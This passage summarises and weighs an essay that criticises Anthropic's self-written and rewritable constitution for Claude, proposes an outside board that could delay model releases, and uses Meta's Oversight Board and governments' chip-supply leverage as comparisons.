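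*The Enlightened Absolutists* criticizes what the AI company Anthropic calls the constitution of its AI model, Claude. In this document, Anthropic tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. But Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document, and can rewrite it at any time. The essay compares this arrangement to the rule of Frederick the Great, the tolerant Prussian king whose values did not bind his successors. As a first step, it proposes an outside board of five to seven members that could delay a model's release by 90 days.

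The essay cites Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what people may post on Facebook, as evidence that an enforcer need not be a government. Stanger treats the board as a warning. Facebook established it in 2020 and eventually gave it more than $200 million, but in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the company's speech rules without consulting it. Stanger's reading is more convincing, because the company faced few consequences for ignoring the board. The Dutch, German, Japanese and South Korean governments have more leverage over AI developers because companies in their countries supply the chip industry, but only until the developers no longer need those suppliers.
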